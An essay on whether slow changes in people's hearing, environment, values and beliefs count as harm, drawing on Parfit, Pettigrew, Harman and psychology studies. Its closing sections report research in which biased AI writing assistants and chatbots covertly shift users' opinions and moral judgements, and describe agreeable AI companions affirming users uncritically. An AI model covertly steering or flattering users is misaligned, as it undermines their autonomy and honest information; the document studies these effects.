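Employers and regulators often need to decide when to act on a gradual change, so they set a threshold. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does this in its rule on workplace noise. Every year, employers must test the hearing of workers exposed to high noise levels and compare the results with a baseline test. They must respond if a worker's hearing has worsened by an average of 10 decibels or more, in either ear, across three specified frequencies.

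OSHA's 10-decibel threshold for hearing loss is partly a convention. The agency could have chosen 8 or 12, and accepting the threshold doesn't require believing that a loss of 9 decibels is harmless. But OSHA could not reasonably have chosen any number at all. A threshold of half a decibel would mostly pick up errors in the test, and one of 60 would leave workers without help until they were seriously deaf.

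A threshold also has to be measured from the right baseline. If a worker loses 1 decibel of hearing a year, he reaches the 10-decibel threshold in the tenth year if his employer compares each test with his first, but never reaches it if each test is compared only with the previous one. A slow decline in mussels can also be missed for this reason under the European Union's exception for natural fluctuations.

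Harm may begin before the threshold for action is reached. By the tenth year, the worker has already lost 9 decibels of hearing that he might have kept. The threshold also does not determine when the time limit for a legal claim starts to run, which depends on other rules.

### When the comparison point drifts

Quinn's self-torturer has a great advantage over the factory worker because he can turn the dial back to 0 every week and feel what he has given up. The worker can't temporarily restore his old hearing to make the same comparison. He has to rely on memory, or on other people's idea of normal hearing for a man of his age, and both can change as his hearing gets worse.

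The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this problem in his 1995 paper *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the baseline. By the time the next generation begins, the stocks have fallen further, and the lower level becomes the new baseline. The profession can therefore lose sight of most of the decline even if every scientist correctly judges the part that happens during their own career.

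Pauly later extended the idea beyond fisheries, writing in the Solutions Journal that every generation uses the world it first becomes aware of as its baseline and commonly ignores earlier generations' baselines. He also acknowledged that baselines can shift for the better. For example, someone who grew up with smoke-free restaurants may find a smoky one intolerable, although her grandparents would hardly have noticed the smoke.

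*Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) tested Pauly's idea by surveying 108 fishers from three generations in a region of Mexico where fish populations had fallen steeply over about 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. Their best-ever daily catch of Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, was up to 25 times that of the young fishers. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common, although people who had caught them still lived nearby.

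The grouper figure probably overstates the difference somewhat. Older fishers have had more days at sea, and so more chances of a lucky catch, and people may exaggerate their best catches. But these effects are unlikely to explain a 25-fold gap. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* also found that older fishers tended to recognise a greater decline since 1970 than younger ones.

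These surveys compare different people, so they can't show whether anyone forgot what they had seen. In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Papworth and colleagues (2009) distinguish two ways knowledge of the past can be lost. In *generational amnesia*, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In *personal amnesia*, people forget their own earlier experience and believe that things have always been as they are now. Papworth and colleagues also insist that researchers establish that the environment changed, since otherwise someone who reports no change may be right.

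A young fisher who has never heard of the old catches shows generational amnesia. The factory worker once heard well, so a slow loss within one life depends more on personal amnesia, for which there is less evidence. In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones and colleagues (2020) used large online questionnaires to ask the British public about changes in ten bird species, and found generational amnesia. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), only a few participants showed personal amnesia, meaning they had a good idea of how common the birds were now but remembered no change.

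The same survey suggests that a drifting baseline affects whether people support conservation. Older participants were more likely to know how house sparrows and tree pipits were declining, and more likely to support protecting them.

Not every group shows the effect. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* found that experience made no significant difference to how common respondents thought birds were now, had been at their peak, or should be. Its power analysis suggested that any effect a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice. For one of the six species, there were signs that the baseline had risen. Experience may have made little difference overall because conservation professionals can look up old counts instead of relying on memory.

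### Recording the baseline before the change

The safest way to deal with gradual change is to record a baseline before it begins. OSHA normally requires a baseline hearing test within six months of a worker's first exposure to high noise levels, after at least 14 hours away from noise at work. The worker then doesn't have to remember how well he used to hear, and neither he nor his employer can later change the starting point to suit themselves.

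Even a written baseline can drift if people keep replacing it. Once a worker's hearing loss appears permanent, OSHA allows the professional reviewing the tests to make a later result the new baseline. This makes further damage easier to spot, but a worker who has lost 10 decibels and then loses another 9 has not crossed the threshold a second time. Unless someone keeps the original result and compares his hearing with that too, the record will show a loss of 9 decibels when he has lost 19.

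A record of the starting point is useful even when, as with Ruth's arthritis, it doesn't supply the right comparison. An estimate of how she would have fared without the job has to start from how she was when she took it. Without the record, her doctor would have to reconstruct both the starting point and the expected decline from what she says now.

People also have to decide in advance what to measure. A hearing test won't detect a loss of patience or of interest in other people. To track changes like these, someone could write down at thirty what she cares about and how she spends her time, and ask a friend to write the same about her. If she reads the notes at forty, she may be surprised at how much she has changed, but she may also decide that she was wrong at thirty about what mattered.

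## Is a slow change in who a person is a harm to that person?

At fifty, a hypothetical woman named Nora rereads notes she wrote at thirty, when she organised tenants against bad landlords and went to two meetings a week. She had written that she would be ashamed if she ever stopped. She now runs a garden centre, sees a lot of her family, and votes when she remembers to. She finds the notes touching and slightly humourless. She is healthy, nobody forced her to change, and she is glad she did. But if someone had asked her at thirty to list her possible losses, this change would have been near the top.

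Nora is still the person who wrote the notes, just as a repainted house is still the same house. Philosophers call this numerical identity. But her values, character and self-understanding have changed, so her qualitative identity, or what she is like, is different. People who say that a friend is "not the same person any more" normally mean that his qualitative identity has changed. To decide whether the change harmed Nora, we need to know who the victim would be, whose values to judge by, and whether it matters how the change came about.

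### Being connected to an earlier self

Numerical identity seems to settle some important questions. For example, it seems that we may hold someone responsible for a past action only if she is the person who did it (*Personal Identity and Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005). In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit argued that the facts behind identity are less clear-cut than this suggests. He compared a person to a nation. Once historians know how much of England's people and political system survived the Norman Conquest, they have nothing left to discover about whether the same nation survived. On what Parfit calls the Complex View, the same is true of people, whose identity over time consists in bodily and psychological continuity. On the Simple View, identity is a further fact beyond these continuities, and it holds either completely or not at all.

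Parfit distinguishes two psychological relations. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the later action, or between different expressions of a lasting character trait. *Continuity* is a chain of such links. If Nora has forgotten a meeting from her thirties, no memory connects her directly to that day. She still has continuity of memory with that day if, on every day since, she remembered the day before.

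Connectedness is a matter of degree. Parfit (1984) requires each day in a chain of continuity to have at least half as many direct connections as most people's days have. Suppose, very artificially, that Nora loses 3 per cent of her remaining connections to her thirty-year-old self each year. She has about 54 per cent of them left after twenty years (0.97²⁰) and about 30 per cent after forty. She passes Parfit's daily test easily throughout. A slow change can therefore leave continuity intact while removing most of what once connected a person to her earlier self.

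Parfit thought that these relations matter more than identity. Some people's attitudes to their own future fit this idea. Bartels and Rips, in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, asked whether weak connections help explain why people prefer $100 tomorrow to $100 in ten years. In their first two studies, people who felt more closely connected to a later part of their lives applied a smaller discount to benefits they would receive then.

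### Who is harmed?

Nagel gave a harsher example than the man with the two-faced friends in the same article. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies the few desires he still has, and he does not mind his condition. One could object that nobody is left to pity, because the intelligent adult has disappeared and the man who remains needs only a full stomach and a dry diaper to be happy. Nobody felt sorry for him at three months old, when he was in much the same state.

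Nagel replies that we identify the person who suffers a misfortune by his history and possibilities, not only by his state at the moment. We pity the man because of who he was and who he could be now. Nagel is unsure whether the man still exists. But the intelligent adult certainly existed, and he is the one who lost something, much as a dead person has lost his life.

Nagel's reply also identifies someone who could be harmed in Nora's case, since she was once a campaigner and could have been a veteran organiser by now. But it doesn't show that she is worse off. The injured man lost abilities that almost every theory of well-being values, whereas Nora can think, choose and love as well as ever.

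Nagel also saw that not every unrealised possibility can be a misfortune. Blindness is no misfortune for a mole, he says, and would not be one for us if all humans were naturally blind. But a misfortune does not seem to stop being one just because it is common. The factory worker's deafness would be no better for him if everyone in his town had it. So even if most people lose their political passions by fifty, Nora's loss of hers could still be a misfortune.

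Parfit describes a change closer to Nora's. A young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit large estates and intends, as a socialist, to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think he has ceased to exist.

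In middle age the Russian does ask his wife to go back on her promise. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that she cannot be released from it, because she made it to the young man, and her cynical husband is only his later self. This differs from the case of a smoker who asks a friend to refuse him cigarettes, because we can say addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, while the Russian's judgement is clear and only his values have changed.

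The example has problems. Beck (1989) points out in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit relies on the principle that only the self who received a promise can waive it, but neglects another principle that follows from the same view, that nobody can bind a different self. If the middle-aged man is someone else, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. The wife has also aged twenty years, so perhaps she is a new self who no longer has to keep the promise. She may not even be his wife, because marriage vows end when a spouse dies. Beck adds that the husband has kept many memories, traits and projects, so he should also have kept some of his right to release her.

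Beck's objections concern promises, but harm raises a similar difficulty. If the young Russian literally ceased to exist, his change of heart harmed him about as badly as death would have. It can hardly have harmed the later man, who owes his existence to it and would like to keep the land. On this view, the ordinary changes of middle age would often amount to deaths, though nobody mourns them. Parfit says only that such changes are "in certain ways, like birth or death".

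It makes more sense to treat Nora as one bearer of harm throughout her life, and to use connectedness to describe how much of her earlier character she has lost. This does not require the Simple View. In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Steuwer (2020) disputes Parfit's step from claims about self-concern to conclusions about morality, so someone could accept that connectedness has degrees without dividing Nora into several victims.

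### By whose values?

Suppose we ask Nora, at thirty and again at fifty, to score two lives she could be leading at fifty. The old life is the one she would have if she had kept campaigning, and the new life is the one she actually has. The scores are invented.

| | Old life | New life |
|---|---|---|
| Nora at thirty | 80 | 40 |
| Nora at fifty | 50 | 75 |

Judged by Nora's earlier values, the change made her life 40 points worse. An advantage of this rule is that nothing that happened to her in between could have altered the standard. But the rule doesn't allow for people learning what matters. At twelve, Nora might have given any life without horses a score of 10, and a man who gives up his racism would have suffered a loss by the values he was right to abandon.

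Nora has gained 25 points if we judge by her later values. The later Nora has to live this life, and she has twenty more years of experience. However, if we always use later values, any influence that changes a person thoroughly enough will count as a benefit.

A compromise is to use both. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, favours treating a person who faces a decision as a group of successive selves and averaging their values, with weights. He came to this view, he explains in a post about his work, after a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. If we give Nora at thirty a weight *w* and Nora at fifty a weight of 1 − *w*, the scores are:

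- old life: 80*w* + 50(1 − *w*)
- new life: 40*w* + 75(1 − *w*)

With equal weights, the old life scores 65 and the new one 57.5, a loss of 7.5 points. If *w* is below about 0.38, the change is a gain.

Pettigrew's own rule counts, for each option, only the future selves who would exist if the person chose it, and this affects the result. In the old life, Nora at fifty would never have changed, so she would presumably still give that life 80, compared with 57.5 for the new life. With these scores the new life can never score higher, whatever the weights, because even the contented Nora gives it only 75. If she gave it 90, it would score higher once the weight of her younger self fell below 0.2.

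The result now depends on the weights, which Pettigrew treats as a serious question. If each self is weighted by how long it lasts, the earlier self's objections count for less the faster the person changes, so a covert influence that worked in a month would look better than one that took ten years. The average also assumes that Nora uses the same scale at both ages. A passionate thirty-year-old may give scores of 80 and 40 where a calmer woman gives 60 and 50, and the thirty-year-old shouldn't get more influence merely for being emphatic.

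We could instead judge both lives by a standard that does not come from either self. A hedonist would ask which life is more enjoyable, and an objective-list theorist would ask which has more friendship, knowledge and achievement. The table adds invented scores for both.

| Rule | Old life | New life | Result for Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | 80 | 40 | Loses 40 |
| Later values | 50 | 75 | Gains 25 |
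| Equal weighting of all four scores | 65 | 57.5 | Loses 7.5 |
| Pettigrew's rule, equal weights | 80 | 57.5 | Loses 22.5 |
| Independent standard: enjoyment | 55 | 70 | Gains 15 |
| Independent standard: objective list | 70 | 60 | Loses 10 |

An independent standard is attractive for judging slow changes because it doesn't change with the person. But someone has to defend it, and Nora may reasonably ask why a philosopher's list should overrule her opinion of her own life at both ages.

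Another proposal, which Pettigrew discusses, is to ask which values a person would prefer to have. At thirty, Nora wanted to care about tenants' rights and would have been horrified to stop caring. But that preference has changed along with her values. At fifty she prefers the values she has now, so her younger and older selves also disagree about which values to have.

### Values that a person cannot foresee

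The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to distrust Nora's score of 40 for a life she had never led. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach us something we could not learn any other way and also change what we care about most. She imagines that you have the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful, but they are vampires now, and you can't know what it is like until it is too late to go back. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. She suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

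Nora never faced that choice. She missed one meeting because of a cold and another because of her sister's birthday, and eventually she stopped going. In 2006 Edna Ullmann-Margalit called this way of making a big decision "drifting". Paul's advice is little help to a person who drifts, because she never asks herself the question. But Paul's argument does weaken the earlier-values rule, because at thirty Nora was guessing what a quiet life would be like. By fifty she has led both kinds of life, although she may not remember campaigning well.

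### What later approval proves

If Nora is better informed at fifty, her approval of the change should count as evidence that it was good for her. People often treat approval they expect to feel later as evidence about what to do now. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009), Harman decides to work on a paper instead of going to the cinema because she knows she will be glad tomorrow that she did. She thinks this is good reasoning, since she will be glad precisely because working was the better choice.

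The same reasoning fails in other cases. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she will love her child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks she should still wait. Once the child exists, her gladness will be entirely reasonable because she will love the child, but she doesn't love the child yet. So a person can reasonably prefer how things turned out even though another choice would have been better.

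Harman applies this to changes of character. She imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She now likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind being what others call lazy. In the army she would become tougher and more respectful, and would come to value those traits. She would be glad she had joined, but she argues that this is not a good reason to join.

She lists several conditions under which later gladness is not good evidence. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may come from love for someone, or from the person's inability to identify with who she would otherwise have been. That inability is almost certain to accompany a deep change in character. Nora, for example, finds the woman in the notes slightly ridiculous and would hardly want to be her.

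Nora's approval of the change is weak evidence that it was for the better if she would have approved of the alternative too. She would probably also have been glad if she had gone on campaigning. Suppose that 95 per cent of people approve of a change like hers when it was for the better, 90 per cent approve when it was for the worse, and the rest regret it. If we start out thinking that the two kinds of change are equally likely, her approval raises the probability that the change was for the better from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. Regret would be much stronger evidence, because it would raise the probability that the change was for the worse from 50 per cent to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or about 67 per cent.

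The percentages are invented, but the lopsided result holds whenever nearly everyone approves of what they have become. Regret may also be a poor guide to whether a choice was bad. Harman leaves open whether some experiences make people reasonably regret a choice that was best in every way they should care about.

On Harman's view, Nora can be right to prefer her present life, and someone else can still think the change left her worse off.

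### The contented dementia patient

Doctors and families face the most serious conflict between a person's earlier and later values when that person has dementia. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same simple picture every day and enjoyed mystery novels, though she skipped around in them at random. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had years earlier signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed the disease. If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors treat her?

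Dworkin thought Margo's earlier decision should be respected. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying peanut butter sandwiches, from *critical interests*, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view about her whole life, but Dworkin thought she still has critical interests and that the last person able to judge them was Margo before her illness.

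Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, replied in 1995 that many people take life a day at a time and don't try to shape it into a whole. A healthy person who signs such a document also knows little about what living with dementia would be like for her, which is Paul's point about choices that transform us. Dresser thought Margo's evident enjoyment of her present life should count for more than an instruction she no longer understands.

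Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), questioned an assumption that Dworkin makes about such patients. She argued that people can value something without being able to survey their whole lives. They need only think it worth caring about and see losing their concern for it as a mistake. One of her examples is a patient known as Dr B, who took pride in helping with a scientific study of his condition and had little interest in the games at his day centre. Jaworska thinks that carers should help patients like him to live by the values they still have.

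Dworkin puts Margo's earlier judgement first because she cannot make a new one. Nora can, so his argument gives her earlier self no authority. In an intermediate case, a person's ability to reflect declines slowly, and she approves of each stage with a little less understanding than the last. Dworkin's argument then increasingly favours her earlier values, while on Jaworska's view her present values count for as long as she can still value anything. In such cases it would help to know when she began to approve of the change, as well as whether she does.

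### Preferences that adapt to what is available

People may also approve of a change because they have stopped hoping for anything else. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster explained this with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, and thought that they arise through a process that the person neither controls nor notices. He contrasted them with preferences that a person deliberately cultivates and with those that come from learning. The fox would probably want the grapes again if he could reach them, but someone who has tried both the city and the country, and has learned to prefer the country, will normally still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available.

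If Nora's tenants' group was thriving when she drifted away, she may have lost interest because of what she learned about herself. If the council shut the group down and she then began to find politics tedious, her contentment looks more like the fox's, especially if she would go back to campaigning as soon as the group reopened.

Elster's definition concerns how a preference arises. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), puts more weight on its content. For Khader, an adaptive preference is worrying if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we would expect it to change in better conditions. One example is a woman who eats less than her brothers and says she needs less. Khader does not conclude that such women are incapable of making choices, and she wants aid workers to talk to them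 before intervening. By her definition, Nora's preference is harmless, since running a garden centre is compatible with flourishing on almost any account.

Donald Bruckner objected in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that philosophers had dismissed too many adaptive preferences. Most people adjust what they want to what they can have. A runner with bad knees who learns to love swimming is not deceiving herself, and she would gain nothing by longing to run marathons. He proposed distinguishing good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection.

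This works well for the swimmer, but less well when the change has also altered the standards a person reflects with, which is the same difficulty that Nora's approval raised. Khader's approach avoids that circularity but requires an independent standard of flourishing, which outsiders can apply arrogantly. Harman reports that Elizabeth Barnes criticised the view that deaf people who are glad to be deaf merely have sour grapes. Harman thinks that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, a claim she acknowledges is controversial, but she agrees that their gladness is not misguided.

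### Does it matter how the change came about?

Nobody set out to change Nora, and many such changes have no particular cause. Pettigrew quotes the playwright Alan Bennett on the "dreary safari" from the political left to the right that some people make as they age. Other changes result gradually from a choice. Pettigrew mentions someone who values self-direction but joins the police, knowing that recruits nearly always take on the more conformist values of their colleagues.

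The most disturbing example in *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) is a government that wants more people to adopt children and uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on a man who is firmly against adopting. He gives in, comes to love his child, and says he is glad it happened, even after he learns what the government did. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had proposed that a "nudge", an influence that changes people's decisions without removing any of their options, is acceptable if people approve of it by their own standards. The man's case passes that test. Pettigrew says that people in such cases approve only because their values have changed, a problem he credits Paul and Sunstein with noticing.

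Asking for approval earlier doesn't solve the problem. Autonomy, or governing one's own life, is often thought to require endorsing one's own values, and Pettigrew asks when people must endorse them. Many addicts would count as autonomous if endorsing their values now were enough, but many loving parents would not if they had to have endorsed theirs in advance.

John Christman tried to answer this by looking at how a value developed. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he proposed that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Nothing that inhibits reflection can be the reason she did not resist, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire after considering its history.

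In an example from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is an extraordinarily hard-working philosopher who developed her values over many years. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests, until their dean secretly hires brainwashers who give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up eager to work and entirely happy about it. The two women now value the same things to the same degree, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous in this respect, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life.

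If the dean had taken ten years to change Beth, she would have had more chances to notice and reflect, but only if she could see what was happening. If she couldn't, the dean would have bypassed her just as completely as with a fast change.

Education is a good test of these views because it changes people's values over many years, starting before they can judge what is happening. Christman's conditions separate acceptable schooling from unacceptable schooling quite well. A woman who finds out how her teachers got her to love reading will rarely wish that she had resisted. A sect's school that punishes questions fails the conditions even if its former pupils are grateful, because it suppressed the reflection they would need to judge it. Mele's view also allows for ordinary education, which builds a child's capacities for control. But a five-year-old has few such capacities to bypass, so both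 philosophers need a further account of which early influences are acceptable.

Parenthood is a harder case for these accounts. Parents rarely come to love a baby by weighing reasons. Hormones, lack of sleep and hours of holding the child do much to produce that love, and most parents could not stop it if they tried. If we judge only by how far the change bypassed deliberation, a father's love looks rather like Beth's new enthusiasm for work. One can answer that he decided to have a child and knew roughly what would happen, and Mele allows for changes that people arrange for themselves. But an unplanned child can change a father in the same way, and few of us would say that his love isn't his own. Christman's account gets this case right, since most fathers who learned how their attachment had formed would not wish they had resisted it. But those fathers are already attached, and Harman says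 attachment can stop gladness from being good evidence.

A bad process is therefore distinct from a harm. The man in Pettigrew's example may have a better life as a father than he would otherwise have had, but the government still wronged him. Someone else may move abroad knowing what to expect, slowly become more timid and lonely there, and be worse off even though nobody manipulated her. The process matters for harm mainly because it affects how much we can learn from the person's approval. Her approval is better evidence when she has had good information, real alternatives and people around her who disagree than when an interested party has arranged for it.

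### AI companions and self-understanding

Philosophers have recently asked similar questions about AI companions (chatbots that offer friendship or romance). *The Intercepted Self* (2025), by Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, starts from the idea of a relational self, on which a person's preferences and interests develop through her dealings with other people and her surroundings rather than being fixed in advance. If so, technology has always helped to shape people. Schiller and colleagues recall Plato's story of a king who feared that writing would make the Egyptians forgetful, although we now regard writing as a condition of knowledge. They see something new in generative AI, which can increasingly anticipate what someone would do and do it for her. They offer a framework for studying the effects but leave open what they will be.

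Muriel Leuenberger focuses on self-conceptions, the pictures people have of themselves. A person whose friends laugh at her jokes may come to think of herself as funny. In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, Leuenberger asks what happens when the friend is a chatbot. Her article *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026) traces benefits and risks to features these chatbots share, especially that they are agreeable, personalised and always available.

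The benefits she names are substantial. Talking to a chatbot about themselves can prompt users to reflect, much as a diary does, and they may find it easier to tell a chatbot about something embarrassing or traumatic. This can help them notice inconsistencies and self-deception. Affirmation can give them more confidence. They can also try out sides of themselves that they would not dare to show other people, without hurting anyone, which could be very valuable for a shy person in a narrow-minded town.

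The same features create the risks. A companion that tolerates cruelty may leave a user thinking his behaviour is acceptable. It has only the information he chooses to give it, so it can't point out that he behaves differently at work. He may get used to a relationship that asks for no empathy, miss out on deeper ones, or feel ashamed of an attachment that other people mock. The company also controls the companion. When Luka's updates to its companion app Replika changed the chatbot's "personality", some users found it heartbreaking. Leuenberger suggests design changes, such as letting users adjust how agreeable the companion is.

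*Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* considers chatbots that imitate particular people. It argues that relationships largely define a person's practical identity, meaning her values, concerns and interests, so a relationship with such a chatbot could also affect that identity.

These arguments are based on how the products work, and they don't show how many users change or in which direction. Leuenberger acknowledges that the influence will differ from person to person. But her point about agreeableness bears on later approval. Suppose Nora had spent those twenty years telling an agreeable companion about her days. It would probably have supported her each time she skipped a meeting, and if she now asked it whether she had changed for the better, it would probably say yes. An old friend from the tenants' group might have argued with her. Nora might have left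 anyway, but she would have heard the case for staying.

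## Do people notice when their beliefs and character change?

Nora can compare herself at fifty with herself at thirty because she kept notes. Without them she would have to rely on her memory of what she used to think, and psychologists have found that people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their current ones than they really were. Most of the evidence concerns single opinions, which are much easier to measure than character.

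### Misremembering an earlier opinion

In a classic experiment published in 1973, Goethals and Reckman asked American high school students what they thought of bussing, the practice of transporting children to schools in other neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. The students then discussed the subject in small groups with others who shared their view. Each group also included someone secretly working for the researchers, who argued strongly for the opposite side. The students tended to move towards that person's position. When they tried to recall their original attitudes, their answers were closer to their new attitudes than to the ones they had first reported.

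Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested whether the same thing happens when people change their minds after reading. Early in the semester, psychology students at an American university rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers invited back only students with clear views (1 to 3 or 7 to 9). Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of them read a text of about 1,900 words that presented research on one side of the question, randomly chosen to either support or contradict their belief. They then rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and tried to circle the number they had originally chosen.

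The second experiment repeated this with 117 new students, who read the text on paper and could take notes. In the table, lower numbers mean a stronger belief in the side the student first supported.

| Group | First answer | Answer after reading | Recollection of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, text contradicted belief | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, text supported belief | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
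| Experiment 2, text contradicted belief | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, text supported belief | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students read a text that contradicted their beliefs, and their beliefs shifted by an average of 1.79 points. Based on their recollections, the shift was only 0.44 points. They therefore recognised about a quarter of the change, and the fraction was almost the same in the second experiment.

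Some of the movement would have happened anyway, because Wolfe and Williams had selected people with extreme answers, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time. But students who read a text they agreed with moved by less than half a point, so this tendency accounts for only a small part of the result. The order of the questions may also have affected the result, since the students wrote down their current belief just before they tried to remember the old one.

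Reading the text carefully did not help the students remember their first answer. Wolfe and Williams tested how well the students recognised sentences from the text and how much of its evidence they could report. Neither score was related to how accurately they remembered that answer.

### How people reconstruct their past views

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed an explanation in 1989. He suggested that people recall an old attitude by starting with what they think now and asking themselves whether they are likely to have changed, rather than by looking up a stored record. Most of the students in the bussing experiment presumably assumed that their attitudes were stable, so they mistook their new view for their old one.

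In a simple version of the theory, a person's recollection of her earlier view equals her present view, *b*, minus the amount by which she assumes she has changed, *e*. If her earlier view was *a*, her error is (*b* − *e*) − *a*, which is the real change minus the assumed change. If she assumes no change, her error equals the entire real change. The students in the first spanking experiment behaved as if they had assumed a change of 0.44 points. The real change was 1.79 points, so their recollections were wrong by 1.35.

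The formula also allows for the opposite mistake. Someone who is sure that parenthood transformed her may remember being more selfish than she was. If Nora thinks she has never really changed, she will remember being a milder campaigner than she was when she wrote the notes.

"Have you changed?" is a poor question for a researcher to ask, because an accurate answer requires an accurate memory of the starting point, and the change may have distorted that memory. Wolfe and Williams point out that earlier studies of attitudes got inconsistent results when they compared people's own reports of change with measurements taken before and after.

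People may find it easier to remember changes in the outside world than changes in their own beliefs. In the British survey of bird populations, only a few people had forgotten a decline they had lived through. Neighbours, photographs and bird books can remind people that there used to be more sparrows, but they rarely have a similar record of what they once thought about spanking.

### When people do notice

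People notice some of the changes in themselves. Richard Robins and colleagues followed American students through four years of college and reported in 2005 that the students' beliefs about how their personality traits had changed agreed moderately with the measured changes. That is more agreement than one might expect from the reconstruction theory alone, but many students were still mistaken about how they had changed.

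College may also be an unusually good time to notice changes in yourself. Students leave home, make new friends and hear from their parents how different they seem. They also expect to change, and on Ross's theory a person who expects to have changed will report it whether or not she has kept track. A warehouse worker who does much the same thing every day for ten years has fewer reasons to ask whether he has changed. The students' measured traits came from their own answers to questionnaires, so agreement between the measured changes and the changes they reported doesn't prove that other people would have seen the same changes.

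### Biased suggestions while writing

People sometimes fail to notice an influence even while it is happening. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a convenient analysis later. Participants wrote a short essay while an AI writing assistant offered to complete their sentences.

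In the first experiment described by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote without help. Another used an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour testing. It offered suggestions of about 24 words, and users could accept each one by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without it. On a five-point scale, those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect. About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too.

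The second experiment gives better evidence of change within individuals because the researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, those who used the biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not move.

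Most people who saw the biased suggestions described the assistant as reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The researchers expected warnings to help, as similar warnings had against misinformation. They told some participants that the assistant was biased before the writing task, and told others immediately after it. Neither group's views shifted less than those of participants who received no warning. One possible reason is that a person who knows a tool is biased still can't tell which of her own thoughts came from it. To correct for its influence, she would have to remember what she thought before and adjust for a change she hasn't noticed.

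The experiments don't establish why the opinions shifted. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have adjusted their attitudes to fit what they had written, or worked out what they believed from their own essays. The biased arguments may also have been easier to remember afterwards. If people do infer their beliefs from their essays, they are reconstructing their present views much as Ross thought they reconstruct their past ones.

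Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a similar effect lasts. They recruited 53 young adults in Hong Kong, who rated how immoral various actions were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the actions with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and four with one that avoided the moral question. The first chatbot argued for leniency when the participant had judged an action harshly, and for a stricter view when they had been lenient.

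Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating of the harshly judged actions was 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 immediately after it, and 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of the control scenarios did not change significantly. The 26 participants who began with lenient ratings became stricter by well over a point.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The control scenarios are an imperfect check for this drift because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Their evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is weaker. They infer it from participants finding both chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, but people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

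### Flattery that passes for objectivity

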